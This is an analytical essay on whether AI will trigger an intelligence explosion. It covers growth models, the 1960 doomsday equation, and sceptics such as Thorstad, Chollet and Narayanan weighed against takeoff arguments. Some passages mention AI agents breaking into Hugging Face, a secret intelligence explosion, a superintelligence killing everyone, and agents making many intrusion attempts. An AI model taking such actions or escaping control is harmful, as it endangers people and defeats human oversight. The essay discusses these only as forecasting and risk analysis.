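A rate that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so the law by itself gives no date for a Singularity. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence built in that year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

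Acceleration is hard to measure because "progress" has no unit. Computing power per dollar can be measured, but it can rise very quickly without much effect on the economy. Hanson noted that world output grew at a fairly steady rate from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had a visible effect on the figures, although computers became vastly cheaper in that time.

In 2020, David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He included random shocks, so the model gave a range of possible futures. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. Roodman did not expect this to happen, but he took it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than most economic models assume. When he added natural resources to the model, the modeled economy could also collapse. Growth during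 the Industrial Revolution was faster than one would have predicted from earlier data, and growth in recent decades has been slower than the curve implies.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

An earlier curve of this kind has already run out of time. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Their reasoning was close to Kremer's, who later built on their work. Animals in a crowded environment mostly compete with one another, but people can communicate and act as one large coalition against nature, so a bigger human population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards and found the curve that fitted them best:

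N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Under this formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

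In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. In 2020, 6.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion. The actual figures in the table come from Kremer's data up to 1990 and from United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
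| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the real population was larger than the formula implied. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern says the formula began to fail in about 1993. When the predicted date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion people.

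The exact day was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that choosing it was a joke, since the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin does not account for the formula's error, which was already more than a factor of three in 2020. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that he wanted to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed model into the future, and to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

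The loop broke at the step where better technology was supposed to lead to more people. As incomes rose, people chose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Shendruk puts today's birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a cut of about that size, but they thought it would take a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat". DeGeurin (2026) points out in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that many countries now worry about having too few births.

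The fuller version of Kremer's model includes this change. Populations can only grow so fast, but technology in the model keeps speeding up until population growth can't keep pace, and income per person then rises. Above a certain income, families have fewer children and population growth slows. This explains the failure well, but Kremer was writing in 1993, after the slowdown had begun, so he was not predicting it.

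Any curve in this section could fail as von Foerster's did. His formula matched almost two thousand years of population estimates to within about 7 percent on average, but it failed within about 35 years. Past data could not show how families would behave at incomes that most of them had never had.

### Is there a long acceleration at all?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that the evidence for a smooth acceleration is much weaker than it looks on graphs. Estimates of ancient populations are often little better than guesses. Without them, the evidence mostly shows one great acceleration, the Industrial Revolution, which may have had causes of its own.

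The figures for ancient output are no more reliable. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, calculated early output largely from population estimates, assuming that income per person had stayed roughly constant. The population and output curves therefore share many of the same guesses, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Kremer had a partial answer. Random errors in the population figures would tend to hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. A shared bias would be more serious, but Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the historians who compiled most of his figures, seem to have expected a different pattern, in which great inventions led to bursts of growth followed by long pauses. Kremer also found the same link in three other sets of estimates. These findings make it hard to deny that growth is faster now than it was in the Stone Age, but they are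 much weaker evidence of how growth changed in between.

If growth speeds up smoothly, because a larger economy always finds new ideas faster, the acceleration should still be visible today. If growth speeds up in jumps, it can stay steady for generations until a rare invention changes its pace, and the years before a jump may give little warning. Hanson found that a sum of four steady growth modes missed the data by 1.8 percent on average, against 10 percent for the best single hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The four-mode model has an advantage in this comparison because it has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only three, but it does fit recent history better.

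In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, but growth did not speed up for long. Someone who expects AI to speed up growth has to explain why it would do what those inventions did not.

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, later became one of his critics. Modis argued that choosing milestones is arbitrary because there is no agreed way to measure an event's importance. People also know recent history in much more detail than the distant past. Someone listing milestones might count all of early toolmaking as one but the transistor, the personal computer and the internet as three, and the gaps between milestones would then shrink even if progress had not sped up. Modis also pointed out that natural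 growth usually follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off.

The economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in 2018, looked for signs of a coming acceleration in economic statistics. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, cheap computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth keeps rising. If not, spending shifts towards whatever computers cannot do, and those things hold growth back.

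An approaching singularity should therefore show up as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Nordhaus found that most such indicators did not support the idea. Capital's share was rising, but so slowly that the threshold would be many decades away, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near. His first version appeared in 2015, before today's language models existed, so it is weak evidence about AI that can do a researcher's job. It is better evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration was already well under way.

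### AI workers in place of people

Von Foerster's loop broke because people stopped turning extra output into a larger population, but AI could restore it if companies can use extra output to add AI workers. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a standard growth model to study what happens as machines take over more tasks. In the model, growth can stay steady if people remain essential to some of the work. If machines do everything, including research, growth can keep accelerating, and under some conditions output becomes infinite at a finite date.

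Suppose a machine costs $100,000, can do any job a person can, and earns $60,000 a year after running costs and wear. If its owner spends half of this on more machines, the machine workforce grows by 30 percent a year and doubles in less than three years. The human workforce could never grow nearly that fast. Economic growth is commonly defined as "explosive" when world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, a definition Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report. The example assumes that each machine still earns as much when there are billions of them, which requires the supply of energy, materials and everything else they work with to grow as fast as the number of machines.

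At this point growth is fast but still exponential. The growth rate starts to rise once the machines also produce ideas, because more output then pays for more machines, which find more ideas, which raise output further. This is Kremer's loop with machines in place of people, so it doesn't depend on higher birth rates.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They found that standard growth models generally lead to it once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, because investment can then increase the supply of labour. They judged explosive growth plausible but thought the evidence did not justify high confidence. That seems right, since the models mostly show what would follow from full replacement and cannot show whether it will happen.

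Recent work applies the same idea to AI research itself. In the models that Ord examined in 2026, the amount of AI labour equals the compute devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so better software again means more researchers. With a fixed number of human researchers, and ideas that get harder to find, these models would not allow even exponential progress. With AI labour, the growth exponent becomes

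p = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, p is 1.3 and progress accelerates towards infinity. If β is 1 instead, p is 0.8 and it does not.

Ord also showed that growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at some date, a possibility that the usual equation leaves out. If a quantity A improves at a rate equal to A multiplied by its natural logarithm, and starts at 2.7, it reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three, but remains finite at all times.

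The old loop stopped because parents wanted fewer children as they grew richer. A restored loop would not have this weakness, because a company has a reason to add AI workers for as long as each one earns more than it costs. However, Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation among the main arguments against explosive growth, since limits on developing or using AI could keep the number of AI workers well below what would be profitable.

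## The view that no explosion is coming

People who reject the intelligence explosion object to different parts of the idea, though nearly all of them think AI is important. Some think AI cannot keep speeding up its own progress, because each improvement will be harder to find than the last. Others accept some acceleration but doubt it would take AI far beyond human ability. Still others expect society to change slowly whatever AI companies achieve in their laboratories.

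### A high burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic case for this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad calls claims of such rapid growth extraordinary, meaning implausible before anyone looks at the evidence. Supporters therefore need strong evidence for them, beyond showing that such growth is possible.

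That seems right as a reply to Good's "unquestionably", but it has less force against weaker claims. The growth rate has jumped before, by a factor of about 250 with farming and 60 with industry on Hanson's figures, though never within months. An explosion in the looser sense, with years of progress in months, does not need a thousandfold increase in anything.

### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

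Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much as fishing gets slower in a pond that is never restocked. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a regular pace only by spending far more on research. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

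AI progress can't keep accelerating if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, but most models of an explosion already include this effect. In the formula Ord examined, p = 1 + λ − β, harder ideas mean a larger β, and growth still accelerates as long as β is smaller than λ. The fishing argument gives a good reason to think β is above zero, but only measurements can show whether it is above λ.

Bottlenecks are a separate reason to doubt an explosion. Suppose a research project takes ten months and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project now takes one month, which is ten times as fast, but it can't get any faster until someone speeds up the remaining step. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining, building factories and generating power. This is a strong argument against a runaway loop. However, a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into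 a year, which many people would call an explosion.

Physical limits are mainly an argument against a literal singularity. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them. Growth therefore can't continue forever, but these limits would prevent superintelligence only if they were close to the level of human ability. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics evidently allows a great deal of intelligence for very little energy.

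### Do better computers mean more intelligence?

The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. He finds it more plausible that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it would rise exponentially only if resources grew faster than exponentially.

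Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are roughly logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and each further 400-point gain multiplies that ratio by about ten. A straight line on the rating scale is therefore an exponential curve on the odds scale, and neither scale measures intelligence itself.

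Thorstad invited supporters to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR, which tests AI systems, published one in 2025. It measured the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That meets the challenge as he put it, although a measure of software tasks is much narrower than a measure of general intelligence.

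### The gaps in Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the best-known philosophical arguments fail to meet the burden of proof. He objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the first days of computing, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, and it is not obvious that the computers Turing designed could design anything.

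Bostrom's fastest scenario assumes that AI becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supports this with a hypothetical system whose ability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, a rate he based on past progress in chips and software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind that progress grew, with semiconductor research needing about eighteen times as much in 2014 as in 1971. He adds that doubling hardware did not double intelligence. With these corrections, the history suggests that improvement has been getting harder.

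These criticisms succeed against the two arguments, but the case for an explosion no longer depends on those arguments. Chan and colleagues start from estimates of how much software has improved in response to research effort, and conclude only that an explosion is possible. A sceptic now has to dispute those estimates or the claim that they will continue to hold.

Thorstad does not conclude that AI is harmless, but he would rather people paid attention to better-evidenced problems such as bias and labour-market disruption. He also notes that slower progress would give rivals time to catch up and people time to react, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe without an explosion has more to explain.

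### Chollet on science and culture

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, based his doubts on the history of science. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew roughly tenfold in 50 years. Yet in *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) judged that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, so exponentially growing effort had produced only steady progress.

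To explain this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers took turns choosing the best discoveries they could make with the effort they had. On average the first contributed 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that researches AI and rewrites its own code. Each discovery makes it faster but is worth only a fixed fraction of the last. If that fraction is one half, infinitely many discoveries add up to only twice the value of the first. The AI's knowledge levels off, so its speed does too, and its rate of progress falls towards zero.

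This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that discoveries lose value by a fixed factor. Chollet had no data on that, and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". He also accepted that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained, so the model rules out an endless explosion but not a limited one.

His account of human science, in which slowly growing effort produces linear progress, also doesn't show that progress would stay linear if effort grew explosively. Suppose discoveries become ten times as hard with every 50 years' worth of progress, so the number of scientists must grow tenfold every 50 years to keep progress steady. If AI systems did the research, the workforce might instead grow tenfold every year. In two years it would do as much work as a workforce that stayed at today's size would do in 43. Because discoveries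 get harder along the way, those two years would bring only about 24 years' worth of progress. This calculation leaves out equipment and the time that experiments take, so it is better read as a warning about the argument than as a forecast.

Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", argues on more philosophical grounds that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that a better artificial brain would achieve little by itself. In his view, civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, and AI would join that process without changing its basic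 nature. In a later interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He rejects the explosion but accepts that any problem-solving process can be accelerated.

Yudkowsky replied point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that differences between people are weak evidence of what other minds could do, because all human brains are about the same size and speed. Humans reached the Moon even though the cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket. Accumulated culture may also be quicker to replace than it looks. After three days of playing against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero overtook the knowledge of the board game Go that people had built up over many generations. Yudkowsky guessed that if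 AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, bottlenecks might limit the speedup in progress to fiftyfold, which would still be enormous.

AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example than it seems, because a computer can play a game of Go in moments and determine the winner with certainty, while an experiment in AI research may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. But developments since 2017 have weakened part of Chollet's case. He described existing AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", and today one language model can write code, translate and prove theorems. Such models also learn from a large share of everything people have written, so they start with much of the culture that Chollet thought an isolated machine would lack.

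### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They use "normal" to mean that AI will change society through the same slow steps as earlier inventions and that people can stay in control of it. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

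Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published in the pair's newsletter as *What will be left for us to work on?*. Developers first improve the underlying models. Companies then build products from them, such as coding agents, and early users learn to use the products well. Finally, organisations rearrange themselves around the technology. This last stage takes decades (factories took about 40 years to adapt to electricity), and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

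Part of the delay comes from the technology itself. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time may handle the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30 percent of the time, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan and colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

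Slow diffusion does not prevent an explosion inside an AI company, which can use a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Attackers do not have to wait either, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. The diffusion argument still looks strong as a claim about the speed of wider economic and social change.

The pair also argue that what matters is power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that people get most of their power from tools. A better AI is one more tool, so it makes people more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI. They think chance limits how well many tasks, such as forecasting, can be done, and that people are already close to that limit.

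*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI favors the people by definition, because every improvement in AI counts as theirs. Its first example is chess, where for years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Its second is protein structure, where prediction had stalled at around 40 percent accuracy until the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. The earlier results had seemed close to a natural limit, but they only reflected the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted chess as an exception because speed matters so much in it, but that explanation is harder to apply to proteins.

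Unreliability is also limited evidence against an intelligence explosion. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that if abilities do not fall on a single scale, even a very capable system may fail at tasks that seem obvious to people. Such mistakes make a system hard to deploy, but they do not show that it cannot do brilliant research.

### Why self-improvement does not worry Narayanan

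Narayanan accepts that companies may achieve recursive self-improvement, but he thinks the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a language model suggests small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search" (a hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose before training). At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He expects something closer to the first, because AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check. Self-improvement could make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative.

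He also denies that self-improvement would automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computation removes that wait. This argument is convincing for medicine, but less so for fields such as software and mathematics, where most of the work happens on computers.

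In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples. That claim already looks dated. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The company's AI, Claude, had helped to find it. The proof is still consistent with Narayanan's explanation of where AI does well. He would expect it to do well in mathematics because computers can check the work, as one did for every step of this proof. Alpöge had also guided the approach, and the proof doesn't show whether AI can choose good research questions.

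Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said in an earlier interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI and Meta launched personal agents in the second half of 2026, but he cares about whether such agents are reliable, which is harder to achieve than launching them.

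### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes nearly the opposite position to Narayanan. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years but no runaway loop. He thinks such a loop requires AI to improve itself without outside help, each improvement to bring a larger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

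Some of the friction comes from the research itself. AI agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from achieving the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Companies also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, and people will keep making those decisions.

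Lambert's most specific argument is that adding more agents brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. Lambert thought it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 agents at one problem. Six months later, according to Live Science, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The result shows that 10,000 agents can work on one problem, but not that they achieve ten times as much as 1,000.

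A self-improvement loop can also accelerate despite large losses. The formula for p already accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, and p can still be above 1. Lambert would have to show that the losses are large enough to bring p down to 1 or below. Ord counts even loops that fizzle out as recursive self-improvement, so "lossy" improvement still qualifies under that definition.

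In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a reply to *AI 2027*, Lambert had already pointed out that companies train their models towards popular tests, so a rapid rise in a score may exaggerate the improvement in ability. That is still a good reason to discount benchmarks, but it does not apply to open mathematical problems, because nobody could train a model on answers that did not yet exist.

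### An explosion of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), a group with ties to Google, object to the idea that a single machine will rise above everyone else. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language allowed knowledge to build up over generations, and writing allowed institutions to do things that none of their members understood. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, and they compare its growth to that of a city.

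Their main evidence from AI comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the researchers found passages that resembled a debate, with objections and corrections from different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. The models had developed it on their own, in training that rewarded only correct answers.

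Evans and colleagues do not deny acceleration. They write that the explosion "is already here", but they mean new forms of cooperation between people and machines, not years of AI progress within months. Their argument is compatible with Good's loop, because the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine would be a society too, and one company could own all of them. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky wrote that it matters little whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it behaves coherently from the outside. He added that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together, so larger groups are not always more capable.

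If Evans and colleagues are right, people should prepare to do more than train each AI system to behave well. Large populations of agents will also need something like courts, markets and auditors, with some AI systems checking others.

### What the two camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points on which the sceptics agreed with the people they had most often argued against. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with colleagues including Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*.

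Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and his co-authors that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Before then, automating one part of research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up only moderately. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal. They disagreed mainly about whether that could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor thought strong AGI would need a long feedback loop with the real world, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought automated AI research could produce it.

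Some of their shared forecasts were cautious. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might still fail to book a flight in 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with AI unable to "independently discover new science". The Navier–Stokes result is hard to reconcile with the last forecast, unless "independently" means that AI must also choose the problem. The *AI 2027* side has also changed its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was then 2030, and his two co-authors' medians were 2033 and 2035. A year later, the scenario's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

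Their agreement on policy depends less on dates. They all thought that nobody had worked out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies were doing. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. In a footnote to the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, the two sceptics repeat that outside bottlenecks should prevent self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, but concede that they are more likely to be wrong if companies achieve self-improvement.

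## The view that serious disruption comes first

A person can expect AI to cause serious disruption without expecting an intelligence explosion, or can expect the disruption to start years before one. Disruption here means change that overturns jobs, institutions or security faster than people can readily adjust. There are four separate arguments for expecting it early: weaker AI will arrive before stronger AI, many kinds of harm take only modest ability, laws and schools change slowly, and small losses can add up.

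### A slightly worse version comes first

In February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would change the world a great deal before anyone built one powerful enough to transform it. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, he reasoned, so somebody will build it earlier, and it will have almost as large an effect.

Christiano turned this into a test, which the research group AI Impacts has used to look for historical precedents. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. There should also be an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy now grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything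 in economic history. Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries.

A worked example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little time the test might leave. In the example, AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. AI output triples every year. In the table, human output also grows 3 percent a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth in the past year |
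|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.6 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.8 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 226 | 54% |
| 5 | 116 | 340 | 456 | 102% |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this takeoff counts as slow. Yet AI goes from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in those five years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy would begin when AI was producing only about an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it.

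Progress can therefore be continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the article discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

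Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once people know what they should have been measuring. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year its IQ rises from 66 to 200, the AI overtakes nearly everyone. Almost everything people would notice happens in that year, even though the growth rate never changes.

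People often make a similar point about chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar to human brains but who don't do even a little science. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, while companies do select their AI systems for usefulness, so an AI at the equivalent stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. Language models seem to support his answer, since millions of people found them useful long before the models could do a researcher's job.

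World output may still be the wrong measure to watch. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence killed everyone within seconds, in which case the economy would give no warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that people could lose control of the future before growth sped up. Christiano gave a slow takeoff a probability of only about 70 percent.

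### One project or a whole economy

Weaker AI systems can disrupt society only if people outside the laboratory use them or feel their effects. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over this on a blog in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research to build an AI that can rewrite its own code. The AI then improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, he expected this "foom" to take weeks or hours, though he said in his debate with Hanson that his argument would still hold if it took two years. In this scenario, life outside the basement could be quite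 normal until near the end.

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart failed because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

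He also argued that the advantage of going first had shrunk over time. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, who had little chance to copy them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking land, and half from neighbours copying and intermarrying with them. The places that industrialised first got a lead, but they needed trading partners, and others could copy them. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects shared so little that they were more like separate species than trading partners. He also thought Engelbart's loop had been too weak, because the tools did not improve the brains of the people who used them.

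So far, Hanson looks closer to the truth about who builds AI. The leading models come from large companies with thousands of researchers, and rivals can copy much of what they do. An estimate from May 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, puts the best open models only four months behind the best closed ones. When AI that is nearly as good as the best is widely available, its effects are likely to be widespread too. But Yudkowsky's claim was about AI that can sustain its own improvement, which nobody has built yet. Hanson himself considered the basement scenario unlikely but thought some people should work on guarding against it.

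### Harm takes less ability than research

To automate AI research, a system has to do nearly everything that a team of experts does. Many dangerous or disruptive jobs are easier. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) made this easier to discuss by dividing "transformative AI" into three grades, which differ in how much of society the change affects and how extreme it is. In all three, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Getting rid of electricity today, for instance, would probably kill many people.

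| Grade | What AI changes | Historical comparison | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Practical conversation with computers, automated decisions |
| Radically transformative | Human well-being and progress, on the scale of a revolution | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most economically useful tasks |

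Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI could reach the lowest grade without further technical advances, if people used existing systems more widely. They thought that even the highest grade might not require human-level intelligence.

Attackers need less ability partly because they can fail many times and still succeed. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a computer system. If it makes 500 independent attempts on different systems, it has a 99 percent chance of getting into at least one. But an agent that gets each step of a 100-step research project right 99 percent of the time will complete all of them without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Researchers can correct mistakes and defenders can block repeated attempts, so the real gap is smaller, but attacks still require less ability.

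AI can displace workers before it can do a whole job. If software takes over 60 percent of the work of a ten-person department, four people can do what is left, and the company can dismiss the other six unless cheaper work brings in more customers. Someone who wants to flood social media needs only cheap, plausible posts, which don't have to be true or original.

However, a lower threshold does not guarantee an earlier effect. Organisations adapt slowly, as Narayanan points out, so AI could be good enough to transform offices years before it does, and companies might automate AI research in the meantime. Attacks have no such delay, and the one on Hugging Face came while people were still directing AI research.

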